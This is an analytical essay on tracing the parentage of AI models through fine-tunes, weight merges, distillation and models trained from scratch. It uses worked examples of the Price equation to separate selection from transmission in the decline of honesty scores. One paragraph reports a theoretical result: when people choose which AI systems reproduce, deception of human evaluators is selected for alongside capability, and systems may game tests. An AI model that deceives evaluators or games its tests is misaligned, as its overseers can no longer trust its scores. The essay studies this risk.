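# Assigning ancestry among AI models with merges, distillation and many parents

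## Why a population model of value change needs a parent for every AI model

Assigning ancestry among AI models means stating which earlier models each model came from and how much of it to credit to each of them. This matters to anyone trying to explain how the values of deployed AI systems change over time. Suppose researchers give an honesty test every year to all the models then in use, and this year's average is lower than last year's. The honest models may have been copied less often, or their descendants may have become less honest. Either could produce the same drop, so the average alone is not enough to tell them apart.

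The two histories call for different remedies. If developers built few new models on the honest ones, they need to change which models they build on. If new models come out less honest than the models they came from, the problem is how developers make them, and choosing better ancestors will at most slow the decline. The Price equation, a standard tool in evolutionary biology, can tell these cases apart by splitting the change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to transmission. Using it requires first specifying which model descends from which.

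### How one model comes from another

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. A base model is a model that a developer trains from scratch on a very large body of data and other people then adapt. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples. Merging combines the weights of existing models into a new model, for instance by averaging them, without further training. Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of one or more "teacher" models, and the student need not inherit any of their weights. Synthetic data is training material that a model produced.

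Ancestry is simplest when models descend only by fine-tuning, because a fine-tune starts from the weights of one other model. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and studied the family trees that link fine-tuned models to their base or parent.

### The two-term Price equation

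George Price worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project before he took up evolutionary theory in London, where he derived the equation that now has his name. It compares two populations, an earlier one of ancestors and a later one of descendants. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, sets it out in this form:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) + E[w(z′ − z)]

Here z is an ancestor's trait value, which can be any number measured on it, such as its score on an honesty test, and z′ is the average trait value of its descendants. Relative fitness, w, is the share of the later population that descends from an ancestor, divided by that ancestor's share of the earlier population. If an ancestor makes up 10 per cent of the earlier population and its descendants make up 20 per cent of the later one, then w = 2. The averages, written E, and the covariance are taken over the ancestors, each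 weighted by its share of the earlier population.

Cov(w, z) is the selection term. It is positive when ancestors with higher scores tended to leave more descendants, and negative when they tended to leave fewer. E[w(z′ − z)] is the transmission term, the average change in score from ancestors to their descendants, weighted by how many descendants each ancestor left.

The derivation takes a few lines of algebra. Write q for an ancestor's share of the earlier population and q′ for the share of the later population that descends from it. The earlier mean is the sum of qz over all ancestors and the later mean is the sum of q′z′. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* obtains the difference from the rule for the change in a product:

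Σq′z′ − Σqz = Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z)

The first sum on the right holds the ancestors' scores fixed and lets their shares change. Since q′ = qw and the average of w is 1, it equals the covariance of w and z. The second sum holds the new shares fixed and lets the scores change, so it equals E[w(z′ − z)]. The derivation requires no assumptions about genes or organisms.

Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, illustrates the split with a grocer's three apples, of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A shopper handles all three roughly, which takes 0.05 off each, and buys the best. Average quality goes from 0.5 in the shop to 0.85 in the basket, with selection contributing +0.4 and handling −0.05. The apple in the basket is the same apple that was in the shop, so its ancestry is already known. For an AI model, someone has to establish which earlier model or models it came from.

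### A population of fine-tunes

In a hypothetical example, three models called Ash, Birch and Cedar each made up a third of the population last year. This year six models are in use, each fine-tuned from exactly one of those three.

| Ancestor | Honesty score z | Scores of its fine-tunes | Relative fitness w | Their mean z′ | z′ − z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
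| Birch | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Cedar | 0.3 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Ash was a third of the old population, and its one fine-tune is a sixth of the new one, so Ash has w = 0.5. The mean score fell by 0.2, from 0.6 last year to 0.4 this year.

The selection term is the average of w × z, which is (0.45 + 0.60 + 0.45)/3 = 0.5, minus the mean of z, which is 0.6, giving −0.1. The transmission term is the average of w × (z′ − z), which is (−0.05 − 0.10 − 0.15)/3 = −0.1. So half the fall came from developers' preference for the less honest ancestors, and half from fine-tuning, which lowered every lineage by a tenth of a point on average. If developers had built equally on all three and fine-tuning had caused the same loss in each lineage, the mean would have fallen only to 0.5.

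With so few models, Ash may have done poorly by chance, because of who needed what that year. Gardner accounts for chance by defining fitness as an expectation over all the ways the later population might have turned out, rather than as the number of descendants an ancestor actually had. For a real population of AI models, we would have to estimate that expectation.

### What happens without the ancestry

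Two columns of the table, w and z′, depend on knowing which ancestor each fine-tune came from. Without that knowledge, we have only three old scores and six new ones. We can still see the fall of 0.2, but we can't assign any ancestor a fitness or calculate z′ − z, so both terms of the equation are undefined.

A mistaken ancestry is in a way worse than a missing one, because the calculation still yields an answer. Suppose the fine-tune with a score of 0.3 really came from Ash, but somebody filed it under Cedar by mistake. Each ancestor now has two descendants, every w is 1, and the selection term is zero, so transmission accounts for the whole fall of 0.2. If the fine-tune with a score of 0.2 is also moved from Cedar to Ash, the selection term becomes +0.1 and the transmission term becomes −0.3. Developers then appear to have favoured honest models while fine-tuning made them less honest,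 even though all nine scores are the same in the three versions.

The sum is −0.2 every time because the equation is an identity. Gardner stresses that it rearranges definitions and makes no prediction. Van Veelen and colleagues, whom Gardner quotes, criticise it for this, comparing it to a footballer's answer that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this answer is useful to a child who does not yet know the aim of the game, and that the equation similarly supplies a general definition of selection, which no model with special assumptions could do. That seems a fair defence of the equation as a definition. But the criticism matters in practice for AI ancestry, because the equation balances for any family tree and so cannot be used to detect a wrong one.

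Without ancestry records, each new model could be matched to the old model it most resembles, a substitution Mann warns against. In his example, a population is sorted by height, with one type at 160 cm and another at 170 cm. A child of the shorter type who grows to 170 cm still counts towards the average of the shorter type's descendants, even though the child's height matches the taller type. Matching by resemblance would also make the transmission term look small, because it pairs every descendant with the ancestor nearest to it in score.

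Laufer and colleagues measured similarity between models on Hugging Face using their metadata and model cards, the pages that describe them. Models in the same family resembled one another, but two siblings tended to be more alike than a parent and its child. They attribute this to fast, directed mutation, meaning that fine-tunes of one parent tend to change quickly and in the same direction. They did not measure honesty scores, but if values behave the same way, the closest match to a model will often be its sibling rather than its parent.

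Gardner's derivation of the Price equation maps each offspring to "one and only one parent". Borgstede (2025), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, states the same condition as a relation that links every member of the later population to exactly one member of the earlier one. A new AI model fails this condition if it has several parents, or if it has none in the earlier population, as with a base model trained from scratch on human writing. An analyst can count models without parents separately, but there is no obvious way to count a model with several. Borgstede gives human culture as a case where the condition is hard to meet, since one person may be both the cultural parent and the cultural offspring of another, and he generalises the equation to graded and multiple parentage.

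### A theory built on one parent each

The transmission term is especially important in AI. With no mutation, a population's average fitness can only rise or stay level, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem. Biological mutations are small and random, but nothing keeps the changes between AI models small. A release about "evolvable AI" from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, describes systems that could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a useful random mutation.

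Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, builds a model around that difference. Each AI program designs its successors. A table of probabilities, Q, gives the chance that a successor of program m is program n. A fitness function, f, gives the computing resources that people allocate to each program's descendants. In this model, people control f but not Q, which depends only on what each program does when it runs. In terms of the Price equation, they can act directly on selection but not on transmission.

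Harris starts with the biological version, in which each offspring has one parent but the same type can arise from several parent types, and derives the two-term Price equation for it. He then makes the stronger assumption that the possible programs form an infinite tree with a single root, so every program except the root has only one possible parent and can appear in only one generation. If there are several initial programs, he adds an imaginary root above them.

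The tree makes it possible to follow a lineage, meaning a program and all its descendants. Two programs of the same generation never share a descendant, so their lineages do not overlap, and at any later date the lineages of one generation together make up the whole population. Nothing enters a lineage from outside, so its size in the next generation is its present size times the mean fitness of its present members. Harris points out that no such rule holds for an arbitrary trait, because programs without the trait may have offspring with it. For example, the honest part of a population can grow because dishonest models had honest descendants, so counting honest models cannot replace following lines of descent.

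From the growth rule Harris defines the lineage exponent, a lineage's average growth factor per generation in the long run. An exponent can fall from parent to descendant but can never rise, since whatever a descendant's line achieves already counts towards its ancestor's. A lineage whose exponent is below the root's dwindles to a vanishing share of the population, however well it does for a time. (In some trees the exponents never settle to a single value, and Harris then works with upper and lower bounds.)

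One of his examples shows that a program's immediate fitness can be a poor guide to how much it will matter as an ancestor. The root has fitness 1, and every program has two equally likely children, one slightly fitter than itself and one slightly less fit. The steps halve in size each generation, from a half to a quarter and so on. A program reached by one step up and one step down has fitness 1.25, higher than the root's. But its descendants' fitness can only approach 1.5, while the line that always steps up approaches 2, so the program's lineage shrinks toward zero as a share of the population.

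Harris's result on deception bears most directly on values. He assumes that fitness is the sum of contributions from real capability and from deceiving human evaluators, and that programs pass on the two independently. He also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which only ever reproduces itself. Under those conditions, the average contributions from capability and deception both rise to the highest values any program can reach. Harris provisionally advises using objective tests instead of human judgement to choose which systems reproduce. Systems could still game the tests, but this approach could remove the specific pressure to deceive people.

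Some of the algebra would still hold if programs had more than one parent. The proof that exponents cannot rise requires only that no entry in the table of reproduction is negative. But interpreting the results in terms of ancestry requires a tree, in which each program has one parent. If two lineages can share a descendant, their shares of the population may add up to more than one, and both could "take over" at once. Harris acknowledges in his discussion that the tree rules out recombination, the merging of codebases and the partial reuse of earlier systems.

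AI developers already build models whose ancestry doesn't fit a tree with one parent per model. They merge the weights of several models, distill one student from several teachers, and train new models on a pool of text that many earlier models wrote. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), which sets out a population-genetic framework for models over many generations, cites work on merging, on instructions that models generate for their own training, and on the machine-translated text that now makes up much of the web.

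## The parentage table and the Price equation with several parents

When each model has one parent, a list of parents records the whole ancestry. Models with several parents need a parentage table, with a row for every ancestor and a column for every descendant. Each cell gives the share of that descendant to credit to that ancestor. The column for a fine-tune contains a single 1, and the column for an equal merge of two models contains two entries of 1/2.

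Suppose three models, A, B and C, were in use last year, with honesty scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Three new models have replaced them this year. X is a fine-tune of C and scores 0.35. Y is an equal merge of A and B and scores 0.70. Z scores 0.60, and its ancestry is harder to describe because its developer started from C's weights and then trained it to imitate A's answers. The mean score has fallen from 0.60 to 0.55.

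| | X (0.35) | Y (0.70) | Z (0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9) | 0 | ½ | ? |
| B (0.6) | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| C (0.3) | 1 | 0 | ? |

Human culture raises the same difficulty as Z, because a person may learn one habit from many people, some of whom matter more than others. In *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, El Mouden, André and colleagues treat culture as an inheritance system partly independent of genes and use the Price equation to define fitness and relatedness for it. Borgstede suggests giving a pair of people a larger number the more strongly one influences the other's behaviour, but concedes that influence is often hard to measure. Nobody has measured how much of Z's honesty came from A and how much from C, so it makes sense to try several values for these shares and see what changes.

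### An equation for any pattern of links

Gardner's version of the Price equation requires one parent per descendant. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, interprets the equation so that several ancestors can each take a fraction of one descendant, but every descendant must still have an ancestor. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *GENERALIZATION OF THE PRICE EQUATION FOR EVOLUTIONARY CHANGE*, allow any pattern of causal links between the two populations, including descendants with no ancestors. The Price equation is a special case of theirs. By Frank's account, they start from the number of connections between each ancestor and each descendant, but the algebra is the same if the numbers are fractions.

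To use it, add up each row of the parentage table and divide the row totals by their average. The result, c, measures how much each ancestor contributed compared with the average ancestor. Do the same with the columns to get c′, which measures how much parentage each descendant has compared with the average descendant. Both c and c′ then have a mean of 1. In plain notation, the equation is:

change in mean z = Cov(c, z) + average over links of (z′ − z) − Cov(c′, z′)

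A link is any cell with a number above zero, and a link of ½ counts half as much in the average as a link of 1.

The derivation needs two averages. If we average the ancestors' scores over all the links, each ancestor counts in proportion to its row total, so the result is the mean of c × z. Since c has a mean of 1, this equals the ordinary mean of z plus Cov(c, z). By the same reasoning, the average of the descendants' scores over all the links equals the ordinary mean of z′ plus Cov(c′, z′). Subtracting the first average from the second gives:

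average over links of (z′ − z) = change in mean z + Cov(c′, z′) − Cov(c, z)

Moving the two covariances to the other side gives the equation. They are covariances over a whole population, as Frank points out in replying to critics who object to the term, so the calculation divides by the number of models. Many spreadsheets offer a sample covariance, which divides by one less than that, and the terms would then not add up to the change.

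Kerr and Godfrey-Smith describe their equation as structurally symmetric. Swapping the ancestors and descendants swaps the two covariances and reverses every sign. The signs should reverse, because a fall in honesty becomes a rise when time is reversed. The Price equation lacks this symmetry because it lets an ancestor have any number of descendants but gives every descendant the same total parentage.

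That restriction also removes the third term. If the shares in every column sum to one, then c′ is 1 for every descendant, and the covariance of a constant with any variable is zero. The first term is then the usual selection term, with c equal to relative fitness w, and the second is the transmission term. The number of parents can vary from one descendant to the next. In Borgstede's example, honeybee daughters have half a share from each parent, while sons have a whole share from their mother. One table can therefore include both fine-tunes and merges under the same rule.

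When the parents' shares sum to one, we can also calculate transmission for each descendant by subtracting the weighted average of its parents' scores from its own score. Y's honesty score is 0.70 and its parents average 0.75, so merging lowered the score by 0.05. Compared with A alone, Y seems to have lost 0.20, but 0.15 of that came from averaging A with B. Compared with B alone, Y seems to have gained 0.10. *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution* (Queller, 2017) describes a similar effect in biology, where the offspring of exceptional parents tend to be less exceptional, partly because their parents' genes recombine with those of more ordinary mates.

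### Who gets the credit for Z

The first assignment gives C all the credit for Z, because Z began as a copy of C. The row totals are then 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 2 for C. Their mean is already 1, so they need no rescaling. The selection term is the average of c × z minus the old mean, or (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.60)/3 − 0.60 = −0.15. X is 0.05 above C, Y is 0.05 below the average of its parents, and Z is 0.30 above C. The transmission term is the average of these differences, +0.10.

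If A instead gets all the credit for Z, because Z learned its answers from A, the row totals become 1.5, 0.5 and 1, and selection becomes +0.05. Z now counts as a loss of 0.30, so transmission becomes −0.10. The table below adds two more possibilities.

| Credit for Z | Selection | Transmission | Third term | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to C | −0.15 | +0.10 | 0 | −0.05 |
| All to A | +0.05 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.05 |
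| Half to each | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Every link counts as 1 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.05 |

The mean falls by 0.05 in every row, but the explanations differ, and the first two call for opposite remedies. If Z descends from C, developers relied too heavily on their least honest model, and training then recovered most of the lost honesty. If Z descends from A, they chose ancestors slightly more honest than average and then lost honesty in training. People could disagree about Z's parentage in this way even if they agreed on exactly how its developer made it.

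In general, if A receives a share s of Z and C receives the rest, selection is −0.15 + 0.2s and transmission is 0.10 − 0.2s. The selection term changes sign at s = 0.75. The 0.2 is the gap of 0.6 between the two candidate parents multiplied by Z's weight of one third in the new population. So a single student of doubtful parentage matters little among thousands of models, unless people use it far more than the others. Borgstede's equation lets each model have its own weight. If Z accounted for half of all use, the most that its parentage could shift either term would rise from 0.2 to 0.3. Many students of doubtful parentage can matter as much as one popular one, particularly if their developers all tended to start from less honest models and train on the answers of more honest ones.

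### Counting every link as one

The last row of the table avoids choosing shares by counting each known parent as 1, so A and C each get full credit for Z, and A and B each get full credit for Y. The five links give row totals of 2 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, which become 1.2, 0.6 and 1.2 after rescaling. Developers used the most honest and least honest models equally often, so the average of c × z is exactly 0.60 and the selection term is zero.

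The five differences in the transmission term are +0.05 for X and C, −0.20 for Y and A, +0.10 for Y and B, +0.30 for Z and C, and −0.30 for Z and A. They sum to −0.05, and dividing by five gives −0.01.

These two terms account for only 0.01 of the fall because Y and Z, which happen to score higher than X, each appear in two links, while X appears in only one. This raises the descendants' average score over links to 0.59, compared with their ordinary average of 0.55. The third term, −0.04, removes this excess. We can call it the convergence term because it arises when different amounts of ancestry converge on different descendants. Its size depends on whether models with more parents score higher or lower than the rest. It corrects for the double counting and does not mean that having two parents made any model less honest.

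George Price opened his 1970 paper by saying, in a passage that Frank quotes, that his equation for gene frequency would hold "even for imaginary species with more than two sexes". So he had more than two parents in mind from the start, if only as a joke. But he also warned in that paper that the equation fails if ploidy, the number of copies of each chromosome that an organism carries, differs among the parents. A plant with four copies of a gene contributes twice as much to the population's gene frequency as a plant with two, so a plain average over plants gives the wrong answer. Price's warning was about ancestors of unequal weight, but counting every link as 1 in a population of fine-tunes and merges creates the same inequality among the descendants.

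Counting links is still useful because it needs only a list of parents, which developers may publish even when nobody knows how much each parent contributed. It also measures how often developers used honest models as parents. But it gives too much weight to models with many parents when used to measure how training changes values. A student with ten teachers would have ten times the influence of an ordinary fine-tune on the transmission term, and the convergence term would correct the total but not that average. How to set unequal shares is a separate problem, and the answer depends on the purpose of the analysis.

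### Crossover in evolutionary algorithms

Computer scientists have long applied the Price equation to offspring with two parents. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, copies the better ones, and alters the copies by mutation, which is a random change, and by crossover, which combines parts of two parents. In *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, Altenberg used Price's result to criticise Holland's Schema Theorem, the usual explanation of why a widely used family of these algorithms works. Altenberg argues that Holland's theorem has no bearing on how well an algorithm performs, and that people who took it as an explanation had assumed, without saying so, that fitter parents have fitter offspring. Advice to build new AI models on honest ones involves a similar assumption, since it helps only as far as the ancestors' honesty predicts their descendants'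 honesty.

In *Visualizing Evolvability with Price's Equation*, Potter, Bassett and De Jong split the equation's transmission term into one part for crossover and another for mutation by measuring the offspring before and after each step. An AI developer could do the same for a model made in stages. Testing a merged model's honesty right after the merge, and again after fine-tuning, would show which step changed it.

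A later experiment by the same three researchers, Bassett, Potter and De Jong, shows why averages near zero, like the transmission term when A and C share Z equally, need careful reading. In *Looking Under the EA Hood with Price's Equation*, they ran an evolutionary algorithm on a standard test problem with thirty variables, whose second-best solution lies far from the best one and tends to trap a search. They compared two kinds of mutation, with 100 runs of each. When the typical mutation size stayed fixed, crossover and mutation both had average effects close to zero, and selection seemed to account for all the improvement.

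The effects of crossover, however, varied widely, with a standard deviation about as large as selection's average contribution, while the effects of mutation hardly varied. Bassett and colleagues concluded that crossover contributed more to the search than mutation, at least in the early generations, because it occasionally produced exceptional offspring for selection to favor. A transmission term of zero can likewise come from a population in which training left every model unchanged, or from one in which it made half of them much more honest and half much less. The second population should worry us more, especially if developers then choose what to copy for reasons other than honesty. So an analyst should report the spread of the changes along with their average.

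Bassett and colleagues also define a parent's fitness as the number of children to which it contributed genetic material. This definition counts every link as 1, but their equation has only the selection and transmission terms. They applied crossover at a rate of 0.6, so presumably some children had two parents and others had one, in which case the equation strictly needs the convergence term too. Leaving it out probably mattered little, because if crossover has almost no average effect, children with two parents should score about the same as children with one, which makes the missing term small. The omission can matter for AI models. In the example with X, Y and Z, the two models with two parents average 0.65, while the model with one parent scores 0.35.

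### Other ways to split the same change

Even after everyone agrees on the parentage table, there is more than one way to divide the change. Frank gives a second version of the two-term equation:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z′) + E[z′ − z]

Here z′ is again the average score of an ancestor's descendants, weighted by its shares in them. The second term averages the changes over the ancestors, counting each equally no matter how many descendants it left. With Z credited to C, this version gives −0.075 for selection and +0.025 for transmission, compared with −0.15 and +0.10 in the usual version. The transmission term is smaller because C, which accounts for two of the three new models and whose line improved most, now counts no more than A or B.

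Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, prefers the second version because it keeps fitness out of the transmission term. Frank thinks each version has its uses. The second is convenient when mutation acts the same way on everyone, regardless of success. But he imagines a population in which very sick individuals never reproduce but would have had very abnormal offspring. The second version counts those hypothetical offspring, while the usual version counts only actual ones. For AI models the usual version seems better, if only for a practical reason. An ancestor that nobody built on has no descendants to test, so the second version has no z′ for it.

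Some critics think this freedom of choice makes the terms hard to interpret. *The Generalized Price Equation* derives a set of Price-like equations, one for each statistical model that might have generated the data. All of them are identities, but each has a meaningful interpretation only if its model generated the data. The paper recommends choosing among them by ordinary statistical criteria. That advice is hard to follow for parentage tables, because the six honesty scores are equally compatible with every row of the results above. Evidence about Z's parentage has to come from elsewhere, such as the record of how its developer made it or an experiment that repeats the training with a different teacher.

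*The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* separates describing evolutionary change from explaining and predicting it. All four rows are correct as descriptions. To say that the choice of ancestors caused the fall in honesty, we would need reason to think that honesty would have held up if developers had chosen differently. This is plausible for X, since a fine-tune of A would probably have scored higher than a fine-tune of C. For Z, it depends on whether starting weights or a teacher's answers have more effect on a student's honesty.

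### Models with no parents

Suppose a fourth model, W, joins this year's population. Its developer trained it from scratch on human writing, so its column in the parentage table is empty. W has an honesty score of 0.90. With W included, the mean honesty score rises by 0.0375 to 0.6375, instead of falling by 0.05.

Duthie and Luque (2025), in *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change*, call the Price equation a complete and exact description of evolution in any closed population, meaning one that no individual enters from outside. W breaks that condition, as an immigrant would. Models that stay in use don't, because Duthie and Luque define an individual's fitness as its births minus deaths plus one, so surviving counts as much as leaving a descendant. If A were still in use this year, it would have a column as well as a row, with a 1 where the two meet.

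The three-term equation applies to W unchanged. With half shares for Z, the column totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their average is ¾, so the rescaled values of c′ are 4/3 for X, Y and Z and zero for W. The descendants' average score over links is 0.55, which excludes W because it has no links. The population mean, which includes W, is 0.6375. The third term is the difference, +0.0875, while selection and transmission remain at −0.05 and zero.

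When every other column sums to one, the newcomer term equals the newcomers' fraction of the population times the difference between their average score and the average score of the models with parents (newcomers minus the rest). For W, that is ¼ × (0.90 − 0.55) = 0.0875. Without this term, an analyst would have to attribute the rise of 0.0375 to ancestors, even though their contribution was negative.

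Frank's simplified version of the equation with newcomers divides the rise differently. He multiplies the ordinary selection and transmission terms by the fraction of models that have parents, and compares the newcomers with last year's population. Selection then contributes ¾ × −0.05 = −0.0375 and W contributes ¼ × (0.90 − 0.60) = +0.075, which gives the same total. The choice depends on whether one wants to know how much W raises this year's average (0.0875) or how W compares with the models it helped to replace (0.075). A report that gives a newcomer term should state which comparison it uses, because two people with identical data could otherwise publish different numbers.

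Borgstede's equation also balances with W in the table, but it has only two terms, so the second includes the newcomer's effect. That term compares each descendant's score with one predicted from its parents. W has no parents, so its predicted score is zero and it counts as a gain of 0.90. The equation also rescales the remaining links to make up for W's empty column, which gives Y a predicted score of 1.0 although its parents average 0.75. The four deviations still average +0.0875, but individually they do not show what training did to any of the models. For a population with newcomers, the three-term version is easier to read.

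Newcomers and link-counting both affect the third term, and their effects can partly cancel. If every link counts as 1 and W is present, the third term is +0.0475, the sum of +0.0875 from W's arrival and −0.04 from counting Y and Z twice. The term could therefore be near zero despite a large influx of models without parents. Making the shares sum to one for each model that has parents avoids this confusion, and anyone who prefers to count links can calculate the two parts separately.

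Models can also leave the population. *Evolution with Stochastic Fitness and Stochastic Migration* stresses that immigration and emigration are different processes with no fixed relation between them. In the parentage table, an immigrant has an empty column, while an emigrant has no column, so its ancestors seem to have left fewer descendants than they did. Suppose Y's developer keeps it for internal use and the yearly survey misses it. Only X and Z remain, with a mean of 0.475. With half shares for Z, the selection term goes from −0.05 to −0.15 and the transmission term from zero to +0.025. Developers then appear to have avoided honest models much more strongly than they did, because the survey missed the only model built entirely on A and B.

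## Parentage of merged models

Merging leaves the clearest record of any way to give a model several parents, because the developer has to choose a number for each parent. The half shares of A and B in Y came from such a choice. Many developers use mergekit, an open-source program that reads a recipe, which is a short file listing the parents, the merging method and a weight for each parent. Some developers publish the recipe, and when they don't, analysts can sometimes estimate it from the finished model. But a recipe weight is not always a parentage share, and even a parent's exact share of a model's weights can poorly predict how much of a value the model inherited from that parent.

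### Reading shares from a recipe

Linear averaging multiplies each parent's parameters by its recipe weight and adds the results. If parent A has a recipe weight of 0.3 and parent B has 0.7, a parameter that is 2.0 in A and 1.0 in B becomes 1.3 in the child. The parents' shares of the child are 0.3 and 0.7.

Spherical interpolation, or SLERP, follows an arc between two parents instead of a straight line. If the angle between them is Ω and the child lies a fraction t of the way along the arc, SLERP multiplies the first parent by sin((1 − t)Ω)/sin Ω and the second by sin(tΩ)/sin Ω. For parents at right angles and t = 0.3, the multipliers are 0.89 and 0.45, which add up to more than 1.3 and so can't be shares. But *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the parents are usually fine-tunes of one base, and that the cosine of the angle between them is 0.99 or more. At a cosine of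 0.99 and the same t, the multipliers are 0.701 and 0.301, so in practice t can serve as the second parent's share.

Task arithmetic starts from the base model, B, and adds a multiple of each fine-tune's task vector, which is the fine-tune's weights minus the base's:

W = B + Σλᵢ(Wᵢ − B) = (1 − Σλᵢ)B + ΣλᵢWᵢ

In the second form, each fine-tune's share is its recipe weight λᵢ, and the base's share is one minus the sum of those weights. If two fine-tunes each have a weight of 0.3, the base's share is 0.4, even though the recipe doesn't list it.

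The base's share therefore depends on whether the software divides the recipe weights by the number of parents. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged up to twelve fine-tunes in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They report setting every coefficient to 1, which, taken literally, gives the base a share of −11 in a merge of twelve. But they also describe the method as effectively averaging the task vectors, which would make each coefficient 1/12 and the base's share zero.

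TIES, which Yadav and others proposed in 2023, is meant to stop the parents' changes from cancelling out. It keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, chooses a sign for each position in the network, drops any change with the opposite sign, and averages the rest. Suppose three fine-tunes changed one weight by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3. TIES chooses the positive sign and drops the third change. The version that Hitit and colleagues give divides the remaining total of 0.6 by three, so the base's weight rises by 0.2. The first two fine-tunes and the base each have a share of one third at this position, and the third fine-tune has none. The shares may be quite different at the next position.

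DARE, from Yu and others, drops a random fraction p of the fine-tune's changes and divides the rest by 1 − p. With a recipe weight of 0.3 and p = 0.9, nine-tenths of positions get no change from the fine-tune and the remaining tenth get three times their original change, so the average weight is still 0.3.

Bin Adil and Aamir treat both methods as linear in expectation, so that recipe weights would be correct shares on average. This is sound for DARE, which drops changes at random, but doubtful for TIES, which favours parents with larger changes. They tested this on a merge of three closely related parents, two of which had task vectors correlated at 0.987, so the changes in those two would seldom have had opposite signs. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) gave equal recipe weights to two fine-tunes, one of which had changed four to five times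 as much as the other. The fine-tune that had changed more determined the sign in 73.5 per cent of the sign conflicts.

Model Stock calculates the shares, so nobody has to choose them. It averages N fine-tunes and then moves from the base towards that average by a fraction t = N cos θ/(1 + (N − 1) cos θ), where θ is the typical angle between the fine-tunes' task vectors. For two fine-tunes with cos θ = 0.01, t is about 0.02, so the base's share is about 98 per cent.

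### Negative parents

Suppose that A and C were both fine-tunes of B, and that a developer merges them by task arithmetic with recipe weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Call the result V:

V = B + 0.8(A − B) + 0.6(C − B) = 0.8A + 0.6C − 0.4B

The three shares add up to one, but B's is negative. If a weight is 1.0 in B, 1.5 in A and 0.8 in C, both expressions give 1.28.

The Price equation still balances if V replaces Y in this year's population with the same honesty score, 0.70, and A and C each contribute half of Z. The row totals are 1.3 for A, −0.4 for B and 2.1 for C, so the selection term is (1.17 − 0.24 + 0.63)/3 − 0.60 = −0.08. The scores of V's parents, weighted by their shares, sum to 0.66, so V gained 0.04. X gained 0.05 and Z gained nothing, so the transmission term is +0.03, and the total is −0.05 as before. But B now has a relative fitness of −0.4, even though a model can't have fewer than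 zero descendants.

The minus sign comes from counting B more than once. A and C each consist of B plus some changes, so 0.8 of A and 0.6 of C together contribute 1.4 copies of B, and subtracting 0.4 leaves one. B is therefore fully present in V, and calling it a negative ancestor would misrepresent where V's values came from. It would be more natural to give B a link of 1 and record 0.8 and 0.6 as the strengths of the later changes, though these numbers add to 2.4 and so can't serve as shares in the two-term equation. Another option is to treat B as a grandparent and rescale the recipe weights of A and C to 4/7 and 3/7.

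A fine-tune can also have a negative recipe weight. Developers sometimes subtract a task vector to remove a behaviour, and automated searches may do so simply because it improves a score. *EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) searches over coefficients between −1 and 1 and keeps the merges that do best on a validation set. With ten fine-tunes, that range would allow the base a share from −9 to 11.

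If traits changed linearly with weights, subtracting a whole task vector from the base model would change a trait score by the same amount as the fine-tune did, but in the opposite direction. For example, if the base scored 0.6 and the fine-tune scored 0.3, the child would score 0.9. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) tested this with personality traits in *Personality Vector*. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to be high or low in each of five traits, making ten fine-tunes, and used a GPT model to rate interview answers from 1 to 5. The original model scored 2.80 for extraversion and the high-extraversion fine-tune scored 4.48. Subtracting that fine-tune's task vector lowered the score to 1.35, not far from the 1.12 expected under a linear relationship.

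Subtracting the low-extraversion vector should then have raised the score to 3.65, but the score fell to 2.75, slightly below the original. The results table shows a fall for all five traits, although the paper's text describes a rise. Some of the altered models also answered that, as an AI, they had no feelings. Sun and colleagues suggest that the vectors share general conversational ability, so subtracting any of them removes some of it. A negative share can thus record what a developer tried to remove, but it is weak evidence that the child has the opposite trait.

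### Different shares in different layers

A language model has dozens of layers. Each contains attention weights, which combine information from different positions in the text, and MLP weights, which process each position separately. A merge recipe can mix the parents' attention weights in one proportion and their MLP weights in another.

Bin Adil and Aamir analyse NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, a public merge of two fine-tunes of a Mistral model. In the attention weights, one parent's share goes from 0 in the first layer through 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 to 1 in the last of the 32 layers. In the MLP weights, the same parent's share goes from 1 through 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 to 0. The small normalisation weights, which adjust the scale of the signals between these blocks, are an even mix throughout.

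This recipe gives each parent a half share when averaged evenly over the layers. But Bin Adil and Aamir got shares of 0.644 and 0.356 when they fitted a single pair to a sample of the merged model's weights. The difference is presumably because a least-squares fit gives more influence to layers where the parents differ more. In the first layer the parents are almost identical, so it makes almost no difference which of them supplied it. The even average describes the recipe, and the fitted shares come closer to describing which parent's distinctive changes survived.

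Neither is specific to a trait. Sun and colleagues compared the internal states of their personality fine-tunes with those of the original model and found that they diverged more in the later layers. If that holds generally, the later layers should count for more when we trace a merged model's personality to its parents. In NeuralPipe's last layers, however, the attention weights come mostly from one parent and the MLP weights mostly from the other, so we would still not know which parent the personality came from.

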